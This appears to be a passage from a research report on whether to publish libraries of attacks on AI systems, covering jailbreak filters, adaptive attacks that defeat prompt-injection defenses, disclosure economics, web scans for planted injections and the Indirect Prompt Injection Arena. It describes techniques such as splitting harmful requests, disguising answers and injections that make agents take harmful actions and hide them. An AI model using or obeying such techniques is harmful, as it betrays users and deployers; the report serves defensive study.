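The largest developers rely less on public collections. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are filters trained on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported that the first version reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the attacks held back for testing included strategies absent from training. The filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic has acknowledged that participants in a later bounty program found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions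 in a field.

Knowledge of particular techniques then shaped the next version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past the earlier filters. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text. The other has the model disguise its answer, so that a filter that checks only the answer cannot identify its subject. Anthropic responded with a filter that checks the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate, although two is a small number to base a rate on. The engineers mainly needed to understand the weakness to make this change, and a description of the technique can convey that without the attack strings.

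The production version first runs a check that uses very little compute on all traffic, then passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Participants in an earlier bounty program also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the program found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about injections against an office assistant.

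Anthropic has also adopted something close to Peng's procedure. When it activated stricter safeguards in 2025, it said it could fix jailbreaks quickly by generating synthetic ones similar to those it had discovered and training a new classifier on them. It learns of attacks by paying for reports of universal jailbreaks and hiring outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets. It has also described improving its safeguards using a universal jailbreak that US and UK government testers produced with an automated system.

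OpenAI has a similar process for prompt injection. In December 2025, it updated the agent in its Atlas browser after the company's automated attacker found a new class of injections. ITPro reports that OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

Both companies can produce many of the attacks they need, but a hospital or a small software firm has to rely on what others have found or on ready-made filters like the ones that did poorly in Fomin's tests. For blocking attacks, public data is therefore probably more useful to smaller defenders, and to the people who build filters for them, than to the companies that train the leading models.

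### Ninety real alarms and five thousand false ones

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. That sounds like a good filter, but each day it produces

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms, and
- 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 57 is real. In general, if a share *a* of requests are attacks, and the filter flags a share *t* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless requests, the share of alarms that are real is

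at / (at + (1 − a)f).

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. For at least half the alarms to be real, this filter could block no more than about one in 11,000 harmless requests. If it blocked 0.05% of them, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged, it would raise 500 false alarms a day, and only about 15% of all alarms would be real.

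This limits how much a larger collection of attacks can improve a filter. If new training examples raised detection from 90% to 99%, the service would catch nine more attacks a day. If better examples of harmless requests halved the false-alarm rate, it would block 2,500 fewer legitimate requests a day. The nine attacks might still matter more, depending on what they do. But the second improvement requires harmless texts that look like attacks, and an archive of attack strings doesn't contain any. One public dataset built for this purpose, NotInject, has only 339 prompts.

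False alarms also tend to be more common in use than in testing. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, and it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. In the example above, even 12% would mean about 120,000 blocked requests a day. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% on real users' prompts, no detector that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the attacks were all published and nobody had adjusted them to evade the detectors.

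The harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a filter that was deliberately made far too broad. When Claude Fable 5 launched, the filter blocked almost all biology questions, and an older, less capable model answered them instead. People asking about their lab results were inconvenienced but still got an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, largely by describing harmless uses in more detail and generating new training data from the revised rules. Developers can also use a less sensitive filter if something else may stop the attack. Anthropic lists access controls, the model's own safety training and later monitoring as further layers.

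### Testing against attackers who adapt

Defenders can also run known attacks against a system and count how many succeed. The evidence for many published defenses comes from tests of this kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defenses with adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero.

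| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden checks unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every trial on Data Sentinel; 76% on MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

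For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated method they thought most likely to beat it. They also held a competition, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to get injections past defended agents. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers could compare the two approaches, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

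The clearest comparisons use the agent benchmark AgentDojo, because it comes with its own fixed attacks. The retest kept the defenses the same but used attacks intended to beat them. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% against the fixed attacks and 96% in the retest. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as little as 1% of the fixed attacks to succeed.

These figures are for a determined and well-equipped attacker. The automated attacks could try repeatedly, so the rates are closer to success per task than success per attempt. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be relied on at all, not how much effort it took to break. A defense that turns a one-minute attack into a two-day attack would look like a failure in their table, though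 it would deter many people. However, the contestants had much less information than the automated attacks and still beat the defenses, so the attackers' generous access does not fully explain the results.

The three defenses in the second row are the most relevant to attack libraries because their developers trained models on example attacks, hoping the resistance would generalize. It didn't generalize to attackers who tailored their attacks to the particular defense. Peng's filter never faced such attackers and might well have failed too. The argument for rapid response is that the developer can then add the new attack to the training data and repeat the process. This works only as long as developers notice attacks and retrain faster than attackers find new ones.

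### Why scores on fixed test sets are too high

Training on a benchmark's attacks inflates the score, and a simple formula shows by how much. If a share *m* of the test attacks were in the filter's training data, and the filter blocks a share *k* of those and a share *u* of unfamiliar ones, its score is

mk + (1 − m)u.

Suppose 80% of the attacks used to test a filter were also in its training data, and the filter blocks 99% of these but only 60% of unfamiliar attacks. It scores 91%, and a buyer who reads that number will greatly overestimate how well it blocks new attacks. This overlap can happen unintentionally, because curators merge public datasets and copies of the same attack appear under several names. A developer can also fit a defense to the test without training on it, by trying twenty versions and keeping the one with the best score.

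Benchmarks also become less informative as their attacks age. Attacks usually enter a benchmark because they worked on the models of the time, and developers have since had years to train against them. If attacks from 2023 rarely succeed on a model from 2026, that mainly shows that the developer has defended against old attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

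Errors by the automatic judge can push the score in the other direction. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 were harmful in a way that someone could act on. If that ratio were typical, many recorded jailbreaks would hardly help an attacker, and a defense could look worse than it is.

Testers can correct for some of this. Fomin's method of leaving out a whole dataset takes little effort and gives a more realistic figure than mixing all the sources together. Cunningham and colleagues built a fixed test set of about 7,000 exchanges, using only those by testers whose work had never gone into training. Testing on new attacks is better still, which is a reason to repeat competitions, as the organizers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena do. None of these measures shows how a defense performs against someone who studies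 it, so a developer has to hire or invite attackers to find out.

### What fixed test sets are still good for

Researchers who defend fixed sets can accept all of this and still argue that the sets work well for other purposes, such as catching regressions, old failures that return after an update. The table of reference-set changes shows why this matters. A team that had tested only the newly added attacks on Llama 3 would have seen detection rise to 100% and missed the decline on the eleven other families. A stored collection that covers many families reveals such a decline in a single run.

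Fixed sets of attacks also allow fair comparison between defenses. Adaptive testing does not, because each defense faces a different attack, and Nasr and colleagues say that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses. Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of testing. They first compared filter designs on their 7,000 exchanges. A filter that reads the model's own activations and needs very little compute did nearly as well as one that needs much more, and the two together did better than either alone. They then built a system based on these results and gave it to human attackers, who found serious vulnerabilities at a lower rate than in any of the three earlier systems, so the design choices made using old attacks held up against new ones.

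Many attackers reuse attacks that have already worked. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and the plain wording of many injections in publicly disclosed incidents suggests that such attacks are common. A developer who replays known attacks after each update can at least make sure that those attacks no longer work. Replaying them is also affordable, whereas few organizations can pay for 1,700 hours of expert attacks or a competition with 500 entrants.

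A defender learns the most from a fixed set of attacks when one of them succeeds. If one of the 95 published Arena attacks works against the hospital's agent, the hospital has found a real weakness and can start repairing it that day. It learns very little if they all fail, especially if the agent runs on one of the competition's closed models, on which none of the 95 worked.

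## What attackers gain from publication

Someone who wants a hospital's patient files can download the same 95 Arena attacks that the hospital uses to test its agent. How much this helps is hard to judge from the attacks alone, because the attacker may already know a better method, or be able to find one on a forum in ten minutes or have a language model write one. The gain from publication is only what the attacker couldn't have done without it.

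### Uplift

Uplift is how much a publication helps an attacker. If an attacker succeeds with probability *p₀* using all their other resources, and with probability *p₁* after also reading a library entry, the uplift is *p₁* − *p₀*. Publishing a very dangerous attack can give little uplift if most people who would use it already know it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe three ways attackers could get the same knowledge without a given publication: they discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore the third when deciding whether to publish, because every researcher can say that a rival will publish soon. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is good for a new attack but less convincing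 for a collection like PICorpus, which merges datasets that were already public, because nobody can withdraw those texts. Such a collection mostly saves attackers from having to search twenty places.

Language models have made it much easier for attackers to produce their own jailbreaks. An attacker who can run a generator like PAIR needs an archive of jailbreaks mainly for starting points. These still have some value, since the generator that Damianakis and Psounis built refines known injections.

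A published jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and any harm comes from what the model then provides. Even a jailbreak that works every time gives an attacker nothing extra if the answer is in an ordinary chemistry textbook, but it helps a lot if the model can keep correcting a beginner's mistakes.

### Novices who copy and experts who adapt

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Novices need a text that works as it stands, while experts need only the idea and have often had it already. The zone gets wider when the published material is easier to use. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who run other people's attack tools, ready-made code extends the zone to attackers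 with almost no skill.

The invented numbers below show why the level of detail matters so much.

| Attacker | Chance of success without the library | After reading a description of the technique | After copying a working string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| Competent | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| Expert | 80% | 82% | 82% |

If 900 novices, 90 competent attackers and 10 experts each try once, the description adds about 32 successful attacks and the string adds about 288, nine-tenths of them by novices. Experts add a fifth of one attack in either case, so with the string, an expert's success would have to do about 1,300 times as much damage as a novice's for the two groups to add equal damage. That is possible for an attack on a power grid, but unlikely for one that gets a refund from a shop's chatbot.

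Experts can also read a library to learn what defenders know. Shevlane and Dafoe note that knowing the design of a detection system can help an attacker evade it. The adaptive attacks on MELON, for example, succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. An entry that lists which filters caught an attack string could therefore help an expert more than the string itself.

### Swire's model

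Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan of the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to explain when each is right. Swire, a law professor, separates two effects of a disclosure. It can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a repair or by alerting more of them to the problem. Combining the two gives four cases:

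| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An attack library can hold material of all four kinds. An old jailbreak that every current model refuses belongs in the public domain. A technique that most attackers use, but that many hospital IT departments have never heard of, fits the open-source case. The exact settings of one hospital's alarm on outgoing files belong with military secrets, since they would help an intruder and teach other hospitals little. An attack string that works against an unrepaired product is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it fits the information-sharing case, which is the hardest to decide.

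Swire expects openness to work better in computing than in war mainly because attackers on computers can usually try again. A hidden minefield is most effective against the first attack. Attackers can repeatedly attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods with little effort, and they learn from each attempt, so they soon discover whatever the defender hides.

A public chatbot is extremely exposed because anyone can send it a thousand messages and read the replies. A hospital's internal email agent is less exposed, because an outsider who plants an injection in a message may never see what the agent did with it, and a failed attempt may alert someone. But if the hospital bought the agent from a vendor, the attacker can often buy the same product and practice on it. Secrecy then protects only details specific to the hospital, such as which tools its agent can use and who has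 to approve a transfer, and a catalog of general techniques doesn't reveal those details.

According to Swire, the case for openness assumes that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defenses, and spreads good defenses to other users. Swire likens the first assumption to the theory that market prices already reflect all information, including private information. The security writer Adam Shostack objected to this comparison on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He distinguished between public, restricted, and underground markets for information, with the exchange within an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) as an example of a restricted one. He suggested that the argument holds if attackers know enough, even if they don't know everything. His version seems right for prompt injection, because an attacker who knows three methods that work on a product gains little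 from a list of forty.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when no one has the authority to make them all install a defense. Companies that deploy AI agents fit this description well, but the developers of leading models do not, because there are few of them and a researcher can contact each one privately.

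### Whether AI research is different

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed their arguments from software security, saying that defenders needed access to prepare and that attackers would build their own version anyway. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to demonstrate the second point.

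Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments depend on facts about software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. AI misuse often exploits something much harder to change. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognize one another by voice, and no patch can change that. Detectors help only partly, since attackers can train against them, and screening every phone call would be intrusive and expensive. The companies mainly responsible for defense also employ many AI researchers, so they would probably have made the same discoveries without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing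 does in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

They had in mind people who use AI against others, while an attack library records attacks on AI systems. Only some of their premises apply well to prompt injection.

No complete repair exists for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on" from. The closest parallel in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is a 2003 publication about door locks. It showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and its author knew of no complete countermeasure short of giving up master keys. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to stop it from reading outside text or from acting on anything it has read, but most buyers want an agent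 because it does both.

How quickly a partial repair spreads depends on the system. A company that hosts its own model can update it for all customers at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and each product needs its own limits on what an agent can do.

**Attackers can train against detectors.** The adaptive attacks on twelve defenses are strong evidence for this. Shevlane and Dafoe gave an early example, Grover, which generates fake news articles. When its developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the detector recognized the remaining ones less reliably, unless it was trained on many of them.

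**The weakness lies in social habits.** This doesn't fit prompt injection well, because a company can make its agent ask for confirmation before sending a file without changing the habits of millions of people.

Large developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a published attack anyway, because they can generate many attacks themselves. A small software firm would not have, because it has enough skill to run a published test but too little to invent one. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is therefore weaker when thousands of small companies have to protect their own products than when the only defender who matters is a large developer.

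### What happened after software flaws became public

No one has comparable long-run data on attacks against AI systems, but researchers have studied disclosure of software flaws for more than twenty years. *Before We Knew It* (2012) reports the largest effect. Bilge and Dumitras searched Symantec's records from 11 million real computers between 2008 and 2011 for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that is not yet public. They listed the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus products had linked to known flaws, then checked the download history to see whether any of them had appeared before the flaw became public.

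The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were made public, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. During that time, 15 of the 18 attacks each reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw, and the number of new malicious files per day rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

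This looks like enormous uplift, and it fits the pattern of a few experts holding an attack that many others later copy. The experts didn't need publication, because they had working attacks for months or years before anyone else knew of them. Bilge and Dumitras think the surge in new files came largely from other criminals reusing attacks already known to work.

But the upper figure probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the jump may reflect the change in measurement. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Patches usually came out at about the same time as disclosure, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

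Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared software flaws disclosed straight to the public with flaws disclosed first to the software vendor or a security company. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They report that immediate publication made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a post for LSE Business Review, they explain that attacks also ended sooner, which they take as a sign that publication sped up countermeasures and that attackers moved on when their methods stopped working. Their earlier analysis of 960 clients of a US security provider, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), had found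 slightly fewer attacks when flaws were published immediately.

These results are more relevant to policy than the hundred-thousandfold increase because they compare two options open to a discoverer. But all the flaws studied eventually became public, so the results don't show what permanent secrecy would have achieved. The alerts also record attempted attacks, which matter only if the target is still vulnerable.

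Early publication of a software flaw causes an early wave of attacks, then helps to end it as firms protect themselves. In a hypothetical case of 1,000 attacks on a group of firms, 700 arrive in the first month, when 30% of firms are protected, and 300 arrive later, when 90% are. In total, 520 attacks hit an unprotected firm. If protection never rose above 30%, 700 would. Where the only countermeasures to a prompt injection are partial, publication could cause the early wave without helping to end it.

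Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication had a larger effect in periods when many other flaws became public, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff. A curator who releases thousands of new attack strings in one day could create such a period.

Supporters of disclosure count the rise in attacks as part of their argument because it puts pressure on vendors, and a vendor who alone knows of a flaw can put off the repair. Bilge and Dumitras report that vendors do give priority to flaws that are public or about to become so, and that 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days earlier. The studies they review disagree about the effects of disclosure. Arora and colleagues and Cavusoglu and Raghunathan used game-theoretic models and came to opposite conclusions about whether patches would promptly follow disclosure.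 Ozment and colleagues studied real flaws and concluded that disclosure made systems more secure, while Rescorla and colleagues, with less data, could not find equally strong evidence. The pressure argument also assumes that the vendor can fix the problem. With prompt injection, pressure can get a developer to retrain a model or restrict an agent, but the developer cannot deliver a patch that eliminates the vulnerability.

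### Working tools

Security professionals have a related dispute over whether to release working attack tools. Supporters say that defenders can't test a network properly with tools weaker than those attackers use. Opponents say that publication spares criminals the work of writing their own.

A well-documented recent case gives the opponents some support. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it labels GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group connected open-source penetration testing tools, which professionals use for authorized break-ins, to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, so that the agent could run the tools and decide what to do next. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

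Free tools clearly saved this group some work, but it is less clear how much they added to what the group could do. People who could build a program to direct the agent through a whole attack could probably have written or bought other tools. A less skilled group would have gained more from the tools but been less able to connect them. An automated attack generator in an AI attack library would make this problem worse because it does the connecting for the user.

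### Prompt injections on the live web

The best evidence about real attackers of AI systems comes from searches of the public web. Several groups published such searches in 2026 and found many prompt injections, most of them crude.

Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, and found no significant number of advanced injection attacks, such as the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Its researchers looked for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each text was really aimed at an AI system, and checked the results by hand. The injections included pranks, guidance from website owners on how to summarize a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one site that lured them to a page that never finished loading. The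 few injections meant to steal data were simple, and at least one looked like a website author's experiment. However, malicious injections were becoming more common.

That is the most direct evidence available on whether attackers use published attacks, and it suggests that they had not done so on a large scale by February 2026. Google's explanation is that injection was difficult and brought little return, partly because a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's instruction. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. If so, the small benefit to attackers so far is a poor guide to how much they would gain from the same strings staying online for years.

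*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives much more detail on the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 version of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites or servers). Many were defensive. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to expose AI bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

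Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages. The success rate was at most 8%, with smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input included the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Someone who copied one of these injections would therefore usually fail, but an attacker who plants it on a page that a million agents read doesn't need a high success rate.

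Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account, writing that attackers are actively using these methods. It describes 12 cases and 22 techniques from its own monitoring. In the most elaborate case, a page selling "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Injections in other cases tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger.

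Unit 42's account differs from Google's less than it seems to. Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so a one-line request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one on the glasses page fooled a working ad reviewer.

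All of these searches miss places where a serious attacker would probably operate. Common Crawl contains no email and little social media, and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot worked through email. An attacker who targets one company has no reason to leave the attack text on a public page.

### Did these attackers copy public examples?

At first sight, attackers seem not to need published research. In Khodayari's data, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and 99% of the injections are direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. Unit 42 classifies 85% of the wording it saw as social engineering, mostly claims of special authority or invitations to play a character without rules. ChatGPT users were sharing such wording by early 2023, so anyone could have picked it up from a forum or a joke on social media without reading any research.

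The search method may make the resemblance look stronger than it is, though. Khodayari and colleagues took their search phrases from research papers, blog posts and published demonstrations, then added variations. Google also searched for popular phrases, and so did the security company Forcepoint, whose *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live examples. These searches mostly find attacks that use known wording. They would miss an attacker who invented something new or who encoded a published string so that the phrase disappeared.

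The same template can also recur without attackers copying each other. Of the ten most common templates in Khodayari's data, four appeared on only one host each, probably because a single owner had pasted the same text across many pages. Only two appeared on more than 15 hosts. One of those appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each, which could be the work of one operator or one piece of software.

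The code of the page selling military glasses labels the injections by layer and method, and they use hidden text, invisible characters, several encodings and several languages. It looks as if someone worked down a list. That list could have come from a published catalog, but a language model could also have written one on request, and the finished page would look much the same. Cases like this make it difficult to measure what a library contributes.

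No study has isolated the effect of a public attack library on the number or success of attacks. To do that, researchers would need to compare how often published attacks and similar withheld attacks later appeared in real traffic. The web searches had no such comparison, and the software studies dealt with single flaws that a vendor could repair. The evidence therefore doesn't support a confident claim that public libraries cause many attacks, or that they cause none.

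A public library can do harm even if no attacker reads it, because an injection is still active when an AI agent encounters it on a page that explains it. Unit 42 opens its report by advising people not to give the page to an AI agent and telling any agent that reads it to treat the examples as educational. Most of the matches in Google's first searches came from research papers, blog posts and other teaching material, and more than half of Khodayari's Common Crawl matches were not real injections. A library puts thousands of attack strings in one place, where a careless agent could read them while researching security for its user.

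### Misuse of a language model

The mapping by Guru and colleagues covers attacks that use an AI model against ordinary computers, not attacks on AI systems, but it shows which kinds of knowledge distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's actions to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

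The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical account used the model for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. Most accounts (560 of 832) used the model for preparation, specifically to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network, and those accounts had unusually high risk scores.

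Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the rest of an account's risk score well. The correlation with skill was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002, the espionage group, had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system to chain those techniques together with little human help.

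These figures have several limitations. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the 832 are not a representative sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned. Better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. The score measures how worrying an account was to Anthropic, not how many attacks succeeded or what the attackers could have done with a search engine.

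Even so, the pattern suggests that attackers are not short of techniques. Mediocre attackers already had plenty and could ask a model for more. If attacks on AI systems follow the same pattern, publishing another hundred descriptions would help attackers little, but publishing a program that automatically selects, combines and retries attacks could help them a great deal.

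## How much of an attack to publish, and to whom

A curator who receives a new attack can keep it secret, publish all of it, publish only a description, or share it with a limited group. Each choice affects how many people try the attack and how many of their targets have a defense against it. Multiplying these two quantities gives a rough comparison of the choices.

### A break-even rule

Let *A* be the number of times attackers try a particular attack over some period, say six months. Let *u* be the average share of deployments (products or organizations running an AI system) that are still unprotected during that period. If attackers pick their targets at random, the expected number of attempts that reach an unprotected deployment is

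A × u.

Publication usually raises *A* and lowers *u*. The numbers below are invented.

| Choice | Attempts | Average share unprotected | Attempts on unprotected deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Open release | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Open release with slow defenders | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Closed group | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Closed group that reaches fewer defenders | 100 | 70% | 70 |

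Here, open release works better than secrecy if defenders act quickly, and worse if they don't. Sharing only with a closed group works best if it reaches enough defenders, because it doesn't alert new attackers. Otherwise, open release is better if defenders act quickly.

More generally, suppose that publication multiplies the number of attempts by *k*. Open release is then better than secrecy only if it cuts the unprotected share by more than a factor of *k*. If that share is 90% under secrecy, it must fall below 45% if attempts double, below 9% if they rise tenfold, and below 0.9% if they rise a hundredfold. Estimates of *k* for ordinary software flaws vary enormously. Mitra and Ransbotham found about the same number of attacks whether the discoverer published immediately or went to the vendor first, while Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks increased by 2 to 100,000 times after disclosure.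 If *k* for AI attacks is near 1, almost any improvement in defense justifies publication, but if it is in the thousands, no realistic response by defenders would be fast enough.

The curator can also affect *k* by choosing how much detail to publish. Publishing only a description of the technique might raise attempts only to 120 and still cut the unprotected share to 40%, because many defenses don't depend on the attack's wording. That would give 48, lower than any figure in the table.

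### What the two numbers hide

The average share conceals timing. Suppose that after an open release 90% of deployments are unprotected in the first month and 18% in each of the next five. The six-month average is 30%, as in the table. But if 120 of the 200 attempts come in the first month, the total is

120 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.18 ≈ 122,

about twice the 60 in the table, and open release becomes worse than secrecy. An early wave of attacks is what Mitra and Ransbotham observed when researchers published software flaws immediately.

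Attackers who can tell which deployments lack a defense will target those, so protecting the majority won't reduce the number of successful attacks much. The rule also gives a shop's chatbot the same weight as a hospital's agent, and it treats protection as all or nothing, although most defenses against prompt injection only lower the attack success rate.

The figure of 100 attempts under secrecy assumes that some attackers already have the attack. If only the discoverer knows it, *A* is zero and secrecy does no harm until somebody else finds it. The case for publication is therefore strongest when other people are likely to find the attack soon, which is also when publication helps attackers least.

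No one appears to have measured either quantity for an attack on AI systems. The searches of the public web counted planted injections, but they didn't record how often people tried a given attack before and after its publication. Software flaws are a rough stand-in for the unprotected share. Anthropic (2026) uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, and its partners report them to the projects' maintainers. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports may be recent, so the patched share could still rise considerably, but a patch protects only the users who install it. Still, the 88% without a known patch is very close to the 90% that the example assumes for secrecy, even though these are flaws that a patch can remove. A curator who sends defenders thousands of attacks at once could easily get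 a similar result.

### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked

Contestants submitted thousands of successful attacks during the three-week Indirect Prompt Injection Arena competition, and the organizers had to decide how much to publish and to whom.

Dziemian and colleagues wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as an online shop or a home automation system, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario began with an ordinary request from a user. The contestant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read, such as a product review or a comment in a code file, and had to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the user asked which emails were urgent, and the contestant had to write a marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline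 as read and leave it out of its summary.

An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. Concealment matters because most users read only the final reply, not the long log of what the agent did.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents with tools, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally protect some of these models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

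The competition also shows how cheaply someone can assemble such a collection. The $40,000 in prizes comes to less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, though this excludes the organizers' costs and much unpaid work by contestants. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A well-funded attacker who recruited a few dozen skilled people could probably build a comparable collection, so keeping the Arena's attacks secret mainly hinders attackers with less money or fewer contacts.

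### Strategies and strings

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and published a description and a simplified example of each. The most successful strategy, which plants fake reasoning for the model to continue, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% overall. All but three strategies succeeded between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time. Choosing the best strategy from the list would therefore have improved a contestant's chances only slightly.

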